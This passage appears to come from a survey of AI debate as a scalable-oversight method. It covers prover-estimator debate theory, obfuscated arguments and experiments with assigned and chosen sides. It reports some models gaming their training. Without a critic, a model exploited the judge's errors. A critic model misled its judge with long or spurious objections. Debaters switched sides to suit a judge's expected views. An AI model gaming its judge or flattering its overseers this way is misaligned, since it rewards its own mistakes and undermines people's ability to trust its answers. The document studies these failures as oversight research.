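If A splits its chosen subclaim into ten smaller claims in the same way, B gives each of them a probability of 0.99, because the subclaim had only a 0.1 chance of being false and the flaw could be in any of the ten parts.

B has said only that there is a flaw somewhere and that it doesn't know where, and it has never defended an answer. In the debate about whether a large composite number is prime, an honest debater could also say that there was a flaw it couldn't locate, but it gained nothing by saying so.

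This works only if A knows no more than B. If A knew which subclaim was false, it would bet that 0.9 was too high and gain 0.9. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, where a commenter asked about this case. Irving replied that the debaters are assumed to have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He expected a stronger or very different A to find arguments that B could not handle.

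### Questions with a proof for either answer

Because A chooses its answer, the protocol has to work for an honest A whether the answer is yes or no. In both cases, A needs an argument that it can split into parts until the judge can check one. Requiring a checkable proof for either answer narrows the range of problems the protocol can handle.

NTIME(T) is the class of problems in which every correct "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in T steps, and coNTIME(T) is the class in which every correct "no" answer has such a proof. The program may query the oracle that stands for human judgement. The main results of Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover the problems in both classes, written NTIME(T) ∩ coNTIME(T).

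The fertiliser question belongs to both, because the full harvest records prove whichever answer is true. Whether a number has a prime factor below 10 is another example, because the complete list of its prime factors settles it either way. The answer is yes for 91 = 7 × 13 and no for 143 = 11 × 13.

Prover-estimator debate covers fewer problems than doubly-efficient debate because A must give positive evidence for whichever answer it picks. Some problems, such as the one about seating wedding guests, have witnesses only for "yes". When the answer to such a problem is no, an honest A would say "no" and then have nothing to split. Doubly-efficient debate can include these problems because its A always argues for yes, so nobody has to prove a "no".

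### Provable and stable arguments

Debater A may lose even if its answer is true and has a proof, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a reward for an honest A only if its argument meets two further conditions.

The argument must be provable by A, meaning that one strategy available to A answers the original question and every subclaim in the argument correctly and supplies the evidence for the judge's final check. This excludes a debater that knows the answer in one way but would have to argue for it in another. For example, an A that recognizes an unsafe bridge from experience meets the condition only if it can also answer every question in an argument that the judge could follow.

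The argument must also be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in B's probabilities for the subclaims lead to an error of at most ρε in B's probability for the conclusion, however B links the subclaims to one another. If ρ is small, B can be badly wrong about the conclusion only if it is badly wrong about some subclaim.

The table shows ρ for different rules about the 12 trials. In each row the claim is true and B tries to make it look false.

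| Rule for a "yes" | Trials that succeeded | Failures that would overturn the answer | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 must succeed | 12 | Any 1 of the 12 | 12 |
| More than half must succeed | 7 | Any 1 of the 7 | 7 |
| More than half must succeed | 8 | Any 2 of the 8 | 4 |
| More than half must succeed | 12 | Any 6 of the 12 | 2 |

In the third row, B can claim that exactly two of the eight successful trials really failed, without saying which. Each of the eight then gets a probability of 3/4, an error of only 1/4, but the remaining successes are never a majority. The probability of the conclusion is therefore off by 1, four times the error in each subclaim. An argument whose parts must all be true is the least stable kind, because one hidden mistake can overturn it.

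The preprint defined stability differently. If the probability of each subclaim given the outcomes of the earlier ones changed slightly, the conclusion had to change by less. In effect, ρ had to be below 1. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which B should be 95% sure of the main claim if it is 90% sure of each subclaim. This is possible if errors in the subclaims are independent, because a majority of many pieces of evidence is more reliable than any one of them.

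But B can link its errors by saying there is a 10% chance that all the supporting evidence is wrong together, and that otherwise all of it is right. Each piece then has an error of 10%, and so does the conclusion. B can do something like this in every argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims, so ρ can never be below 1. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability, which is what A can bet on, and lets B link its errors in any way.

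The corrected paper also shows that the new condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs. Li and colleagues built their later protocol on the same quantity.

### What a false estimate costs B

In the fertiliser debate, an honest A says "yes". In every later round it bets "too low" if the claim under discussion is true and "too high" if it is false. It always picks the subclaim where B's overall probability is furthest from the truth.

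If B is accurate, it gives "yes" a probability of 1, and A receives the opening reward of 1/64. B's later probabilities agree with one another and with the judge, so A's bets add nothing to this reward.

Suppose instead that B gives "yes" a probability of 0. A gets no opening reward, but B now has to support a false estimate. B can give accurate probabilities for the trials, which immediately contradicts its opening. Or it can claim that two of the eight successful trials failed, which is consistent with its opening but gives each of the eight a 3/4 probability of success. In the next round, B faces the same choice about the trial that A picked. If it again stays consistent, it claims a 1/4 chance that two of the eight good plots are bad, which gives each of those plots a 15/16 probability of being good. The judge then finds that the plot A picked is good.

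| When B's false estimate comes to light | Size of the gap | Scale | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is accurate about the trials | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| B is accurate about the plots | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| The judge checks a plot | 1 − 15/16 = 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

B loses 1/16 in each case, four times what it would have lost by being accurate. Stability lets B reduce its error by at most a factor of four per round, and the scale grows by the same factor, so B gains nothing by delaying the discovery of its false estimate.

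If B's opening probability is off by a smaller amount e, A's expected opening reward falls by e/64, but A gains at least e/16 later, so B is worse off by at least 3e/64. An honest A therefore earns at least 1/64 whatever B does.

If A falsely answers "no" instead, an accurate B puts the probability of "yes" at 1 and A gets no opening reward. A's later bets gain nothing on average, because B's probabilities contain no errors to exploit.

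### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 turns this into a completeness and a soundness guarantee. Suppose the argument is provable on all but a fraction γ of questions, and stable on all but a fraction γ. Then an honest strategy earns A at least 1/ρ^(d+1), averaged over the random draws within the debate, on each of at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, even if B has unlimited computing power.

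For soundness, take any strategy A might use, honest or not. There is a strategy for B that limits A's average payoff over all questions to

P(A's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a tolerance that B can reduce by using more computation. This holds even if A's arguments are unstable and neither debater can answer their subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

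"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" describes B's computation as comparable to A's, but the bound can be very large. B's strategy is a circuit that can consult A at every step and has size of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question. For 12 subclaims, 2^(3q) is about 69 billion. The exponential growth comes from tracking every combination of true and false subclaims, and the theorem has to treat q as a small constant. B needs this much computation because A might arrange its subclaims so that only a joint estimate can handle them.

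Theorem 6.2, which concerns training, shows that A's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 5ε (1 − 4ε in the preprint) in every approximate equilibrium in which A commits to its strategy first. Two of the five ε's account for questions on which the argument is not provable or not stable, each at most a fraction ε. Another accounts for B's tolerance η, and the last two for debaters whose strategies are slightly worse than the best available.

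For ε = 1%, A is right on more than 95% of questions. But with ρ = 4 and d = 2, each debater's average payoff must then be within about 0.00016 of the best it could get, even though the payoff from a single bet can be almost 1. Each further round of splitting divides this margin by four.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that trainers can tell from A's payoff whether training has succeeded. If A averages close to 1/64 against a well-trained B, nearly all its answers must be correct. If A is right only half the time, a well-trained B can hold A's average to about 1/128. This test works only if B is well trained, because A can also earn a lot by exploiting B's mistakes. In the last example, an honest A earned 1/16 against a B that was confidently wrong.

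### Why A has to commit first

The equilibrium in Theorem 6.2 is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds as well as it can. A can lead because its honest strategy works against every B. The B in the soundness guarantee has to follow because the proof constructs its strategy from A's.

The construction starts with a B that gives every combination of answers to the subclaims the same probability. It then searches for a test, built from A's way of choosing and betting, that can tell B's probabilities from the true answers by more than a tolerance δ on average over the questions. If such a test exists, the construction adjusts B's probabilities to reduce the difference and searches again. This takes at most on the order of 2^q/δ² adjustments, after which no way of betting available to A can reliably find the direction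 of B's errors.

These tests depend on how A chooses subclaims. If A later changes its method, it may find errors that the old tests missed, and B would need to adjust again. If B had to commit first, A could look for weak points in a fixed B.

Nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because every adjustment compares B's probabilities with the true answers, and finding those may take exponentially more computation than the debaters have. The theorem proves that a good B of limited size exists, but training has to find it another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to B for each update to A, so that A always learns against a B that has had time to respond.

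Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a version of this with small language models on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They updated B every iteration and A every fifth iteration. B's accuracy stayed around 60%, A's reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and A often split claims into barely related subclaims. Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters instead of one billion, did not learn reliably either.

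Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not be learnable with current training methods, but they do not think this refutes the theory. Their result is weak evidence either way, because they trained B to match another language model's labels instead of training it through its payments to A, and they kept the debates short. They also did not test hidden flaws, so their experiment could not show whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

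In Li and colleagues' protocol, neither debater has to commit first, because B's rule for sampling subclaims works against every A. This makes following the rules honestly a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues argue that training should find such a strategy more easily and reliably than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Assigning A's answer by coin flip

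The theorems assume that A chooses its answer. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what changes if a coin flip determines whether A must say "yes" or "no". The rest of the game stays the same, with ρ = 4 and d = 2. B gives its opening probability without seeing the result of the flip.

A's answer is now correct half the time, however much A knows. The soundness bound falls from 1/64 + η to 1/128 + η, half the payoff an honest A could earn by choosing. B's opening probability no longer affects A's average opening reward. For example, if B gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, A has a 0.8 chance of the reward when the coin lands on "yes" and a 0.2 chance when it lands on "no", which averages to one half.

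In the later rounds, an honest A bets "too low" when a claim is true and "too high" when it is false, whichever answer the coin made it give at the start. If B's opening probability is off by e, B therefore still loses at least e/16 in those rounds, and it can no longer offset any of that loss through the opening reward.

| | A chooses its answer | A coin picks A's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A against an accurate B | 1/64 | 1/128 on average |
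| A that never bets, against a B that responds as well as it can | 0 | 1/128 on average |
| Least cost to B of an opening error e, against an honest A | 3e/64 | 4e/64 |

So an honest A still pushes B towards the truth when a coin assigns A's answer, and pushes slightly harder than before. The judge can no longer rely on A's answer but could use B's opening probability instead.

A no longer has a lasting reason to bet honestly, because once B is accurate, A earns 1/128 whether it bets well or never bets. Trainers who see an average payoff of 1/128 cannot tell whether A has kept B accurate or has learned nothing. While B still makes mistakes, A can gain by finding them, which should help early in training. But if A stops betting once B is accurate, B can drift back into error without losing anything.

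Choosing an answer gives A a stake in B's accuracy. An A that gives the true answer but never bets earns nothing, because B can put all its probability on the other answer. To collect its opening reward, A has to be ready to expose B's errors in the later rounds. Showing B the coin before it gives its probability would restore some of this incentive, since B could then deny the opening reward to an A that never bets. Even then, A's answer would be correct only half the time, so Theorem 6.2 could not hold.

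### True arguments that earn too little

Suppose A has a true argument with five rounds of splitting, each into ten subclaims that must all be true. Its stability factor ρ is 10, but the designers set the rewards for ρ = 4. An honest A should then earn at least 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024. B can give the answer a probability of 0 and say in each round that there is exactly one flaw somewhere in the argument. B's error shrinks by a factor of ten per round, so A earns only the final error the judge finds, 0.00001.

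This is about 1/24 of the intended payoff and hard to distinguish from the roughly zero payoff A would earn with a false answer. A therefore has almost no reason to choose the true answer, even though it may know that every subclaim is true. Trainers can see that A's payoff is too low, but they cannot tell whether its answers are false or its arguments are too delicate.

If the designers set the rewards for ρ = 10 instead, an honest A would be guaranteed a reward of only one millionth per debate, and B would need far more computation to keep its tolerance η below that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, which is about 1,000 for ρ = 4 and d = 5, but 100,000 for ρ = 10 with the same d.

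Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions will fall into two groups. Debaters could write computer-checkable proofs for claims that need exact reasoning, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. In their forum post, Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that pieces of it are independent.

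Another limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average over questions. If A is right on 95% of them, its mistakes could all be on one rare kind of question, such as those about a particular drug. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed an average-case analysis was necessary. But Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, have since proved a guarantee for the same class of stable problems that holds for every individual question.

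In their protocol, a false answer loses a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, or 1/16 for ρ = 4 and d = 2. About 72 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to check such an argument reliably, so a better protocol of this type cannot check delicate arguments with far fewer queries.

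Human bias is also a problem for an accurate B. Charlie Steiner asked on the forum what would happen if people always rated negatively worded claims as improbable. A writes the subclaims, so it could word them so that the judge's answers contradict one another. B would lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He said systematic bias could make the result unsafe even if people checked every branch of the argument, but that some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias.

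### Does the protocol solve the original examples?

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, said in a comment on the forum post that the technical work impressed her. But she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for debates that split claims into subclaims. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

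Irving agreed with this comment and said his team hoped for more experiments with people and datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments. He thought most later experiments had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem.

Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked Barnes why she did not see the paper as a substantial advance. She replied that the key point was probably that the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. She said she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, in which the task was to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She had never claimed that it was impossible to get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Neither Brown-Cohen nor Irving replied to this in the thread over the following months.

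Barnes's objection still holds under the corrected theorem. In her physics debates, a debater could no longer win with the false argument about water pressure just because nobody could find its flaw, which is an improvement on the 2019 rules. But a true argument as large and delicate would earn almost nothing either. The forum post concedes this, saying that the paper offers one route to stability but does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

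The correction does address a narrower complaint. When another commenter asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes said the preprint's definition seemed very strong, because it ruled out every argument in which errors can add up. In her view, the important factor was how quickly exploring the argument gives evidence about which debater is dishonest, and the corrected ρ roughly measures this. An argument with three parts that must all be true has ρ = 3, so the protocol can handle it if there are only a few rounds of splitting.

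Irving added that A must also be able to answer the subclaims. Without that condition, one could rewrite almost any problem in terms of polynomials, so that many independent checks bear on the same answer. The argument would be stable, but A could not know whether its subclaims were true.

Barnes saw two ways debate might still cope with obfuscation. Debaters might usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know, although she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as translating a language without parallel texts. Or a protocol might detect when debaters could quickly tell which branch of an argument contained a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often do this with a proposed lemma, even in a long proof where one false step would invalidate the conclusion. In prover-estimator debate, A gets little credit for such a proof, because the rewards depend on how delicate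 the argument is, not on how easily the debaters could find a mistake in it.

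## Experiments with assigned and chosen sides

The first experiment on AI debate used assigned sides and no language. In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed two players an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and hid it from the judge. One player had to claim the true digit and the other a false one. The players took turns revealing one pixel to the judge, up to a total of four or six. They could reveal only pixels from the pen strokes and couldn't falsify them.

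The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random stroke pixels. The players were not trained. Instead, a program picked each move by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations and using the judge to evaluate the outcome of each. The table gives the results, averaged over who moved first.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest player wins if the liar must commit |
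|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar that commits must name its false digit before any pixel is revealed. The honest player then only has to make the true digit look more likely than that one. If the image is a 7 and the liar says "1", the honest player can reveal pixels from the top bar, which a 1 lacks. If the liar says "9", other pixels may work better. Without commitment, the liar wins if the judge's best guess is any of the nine wrong digits. The honest player must rule out all nine with the same small number of pixels, while the liar steers the judge toward whichever one is still plausible.

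Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. With four pixels and a liar that could adapt, the honest player won 68.4% of games when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first. Against a committed liar, it won 86.7% moving second and 83.8% moving first. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passes easily for an 8, for example, probably because the rules did not let the honest player show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

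### From forced lying to free choice

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers in training, but in their experiment they forced one player to lie. They reasoned that if honesty beats every liar, it is the best strategy, so a player trained to play optimally would choose it. Forcing someone to lie is especially useful with human players, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. They also built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. They suggested assigning the sides at random. In informal games, they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

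The inference holds only if an honest debater can beat the best possible liar. The MNIST search came fairly close to testing this, because the game is small and the program could query the judge freely. Nobody can search through all possible arguments in English, so an experiment with people or language models tests honest debaters only against the liars who took part.

The honest side also has to win on each question, because a free debater chooses its side question by question. For each MNIST image, the experimenters tried all nine lies and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any succeeded. With six pixels, some lie succeeded on 11.1% of the images. A player that could recognize those images would have a reason to lie about them, even though honesty wins on average. Suppose that in a larger experiment the honest side wins 80% of debates on 80 easy questions and 30% on 20 hard ones.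 It wins 70% overall, but a free debater that can identify the hard questions will defend the false answer on them.

An assigned-side test also tells the honest player which answer is true, whereas a free debater has to work it out. Suppose it identifies the true answer with probability p, its opponent takes the other side, and whoever has the true side wins with probability w. Arguing for the answer it believes then raises its chance of winning, compared with arguing for the other one, by

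(2p − 1)(2w − 1).

If p is 0.84, a debater that argues for what it believes does about 27 percentage points better when w is 0.7 and about 7 points worse when w is 0.45.

When debaters don't play optimally, w is the win rate at their current skill level. Defending a true answer may take more practice than attacking it, so w could start below one half and rise above it only later. Debaters who choose their own answers might then learn to avoid true ones before they become good at defending them. Assigned sides prevent this, because one debater always has to practise defending the truth. But a test with assigned sides can't show what happens when both debaters choose the same answer, which is the outcome Irving and colleagues hoped for.

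### Debaters that argue for the answer they prefer

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debates where a debater defends an assigned answer with debates where it defends the answer it prefers. They sampled 128 questions, each with two possible answers, from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had to draw on a text that the judge couldn't see. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science without hidden text, and one used images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

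The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. When the experimenters assigned the answers to be defended, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Compared with having judges answer alone, debate helped all but the weakest judge on questions with a hidden text, where the debaters could quote passages. On text questions without a hidden text, it gave the two middling judges little or no benefit and made the strongest judge less accurate.

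Consultancy with assigned answers is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the AI choose its answer. He argued that this can work even with an AI that may be scheming against its supervisors, as long as they train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

Kenton and colleagues tested this form of consultancy and added a matching form of debate, in which one debater argues for its preferred answer and the other has to oppose it. The preferred answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

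Debate then lost its lead. Judges were more accurate with consultancy on the questions with a hidden text. On the rest, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. This is not very surprising, since a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right on 71% to 88% of questions. But when the model's preferred answer was wrong, judges rejected it far more often if an opponent had argued against it, although they also rejected a few more correct answers. For training, catching wrong answers may matter more, because a judge who accepts them rewards the model for its mistakes.

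However, the debaters did not really choose their sides. The experimenters asked the model each question outside the debate and took its reply as its preferred answer. They then went back to the debates they had already run with assigned sides and marked the debater whose side matched that reply. The arguments were therefore the same in both conditions, so the judges' overall accuracy had to be almost the same too. The experiment shows how judges respond to a model's sincere mistakes, but not which answer a model would pick to win. Kenton and colleagues suggested a further version in which both debaters choose and may pick the same answer.

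They found that every model they tested was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, so w was above one half for these debaters and judges. They caution that all the models had been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at lying. Of 12 debates about logic puzzles that the strongest judge decided wrongly, 11 were lost because of the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often found the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it. These losses differ from those caused by obfuscated arguments, where the debater cannot find the flaw.

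### Choosing the side the judge will like

In a study of questions with no true answers, models did choose their sides to win. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first asked four language models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when they reworded the question. Before a debate, they told a model that its goal was to convince the judge and asked it to choose a position to defend. They also described the judge as likely to disagree with the model's own view.

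The models often switched to the position that the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched when the experimenters did not describe the judge. A model that chooses freely may therefore pick the side it expects the judge to favour, which is a problem if the judge starts out with a false belief.

Switching may even have made the debaters less likely to win. All four persuaded the judge, a smaller model instructed to be objective, more often when they argued for their own view. However, another model that compared single arguments out of context rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. In consultancy, models were also more persuasive when they argued for their own view, whether they had selected the position or the experimenters had assigned it. Carro and colleagues leave open how the choice itself affects a model's chance of winning. Because their questions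 have no agreed answers, the study also can't show whether letting models choose freely leads to true ones.

### When the second debater is a critic

In other recent experiments, one model answers freely and a second criticizes the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic may also agree with the answer. The judge sees a programming problem or a visual puzzle, the first model's solution and the critic's opinion of it, and decides whether the solution is correct. For three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points over consultancy with a chosen answer. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

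On the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a critic rewarded for winning would still agree with a correct solution.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticizes her solution, and a weaker model acts as judge, voting eight times on whether her final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers compared this model with one that learned from the same judge without a critic.

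Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its rewards rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the accuracy also lasted as training continued. That matters when nobody knows the right answers, because trainers then can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

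Kenton and colleagues describe this as debate without assigned sides, which is true of Alice. They tried two sets of instructions for Bob, one telling him to confirm correct solutions and the other telling him to make the strongest case against every solution. Under both, Bob's reward was higher when Alice lost. When her solution was correct, he could increase his reward only by misleading the judge, so he had an incentive to argue against her even when he was told to confirm correct solutions.

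In early runs, Bob misled the judge. His criticisms grew longer, and because the judge favoured long texts, he won almost every debate. Limiting his criticisms to 150 words restored the balance but left him less room to explain himself. The paper also reports that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

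This division of labour follows one of three recommendations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw from prover-estimator debate, that one debater should propose and defend a solution while the other, the critic, looks for flaws. They also recommend updating the critic more often and having it state probabilities, which experimenters could get by sampling its answer many times or by reading off the probabilities the model assigns to each possible reply. Kenton and colleagues train both roles at the same time, and their critic gives no probabilities. Guan and Hou's small experiment followed all three recommendations more closely.

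No published experiment appears to have trained debaters under both assigned and chosen sides while keeping everything else the same. Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters with assigned sides, but on reading questions with two possible answers, so their results can't be compared directly with those from the mathematics problems. Assigned sides remain common in experiments without training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, each debater is instructed to defend an assigned statement for three rounds and never concede.
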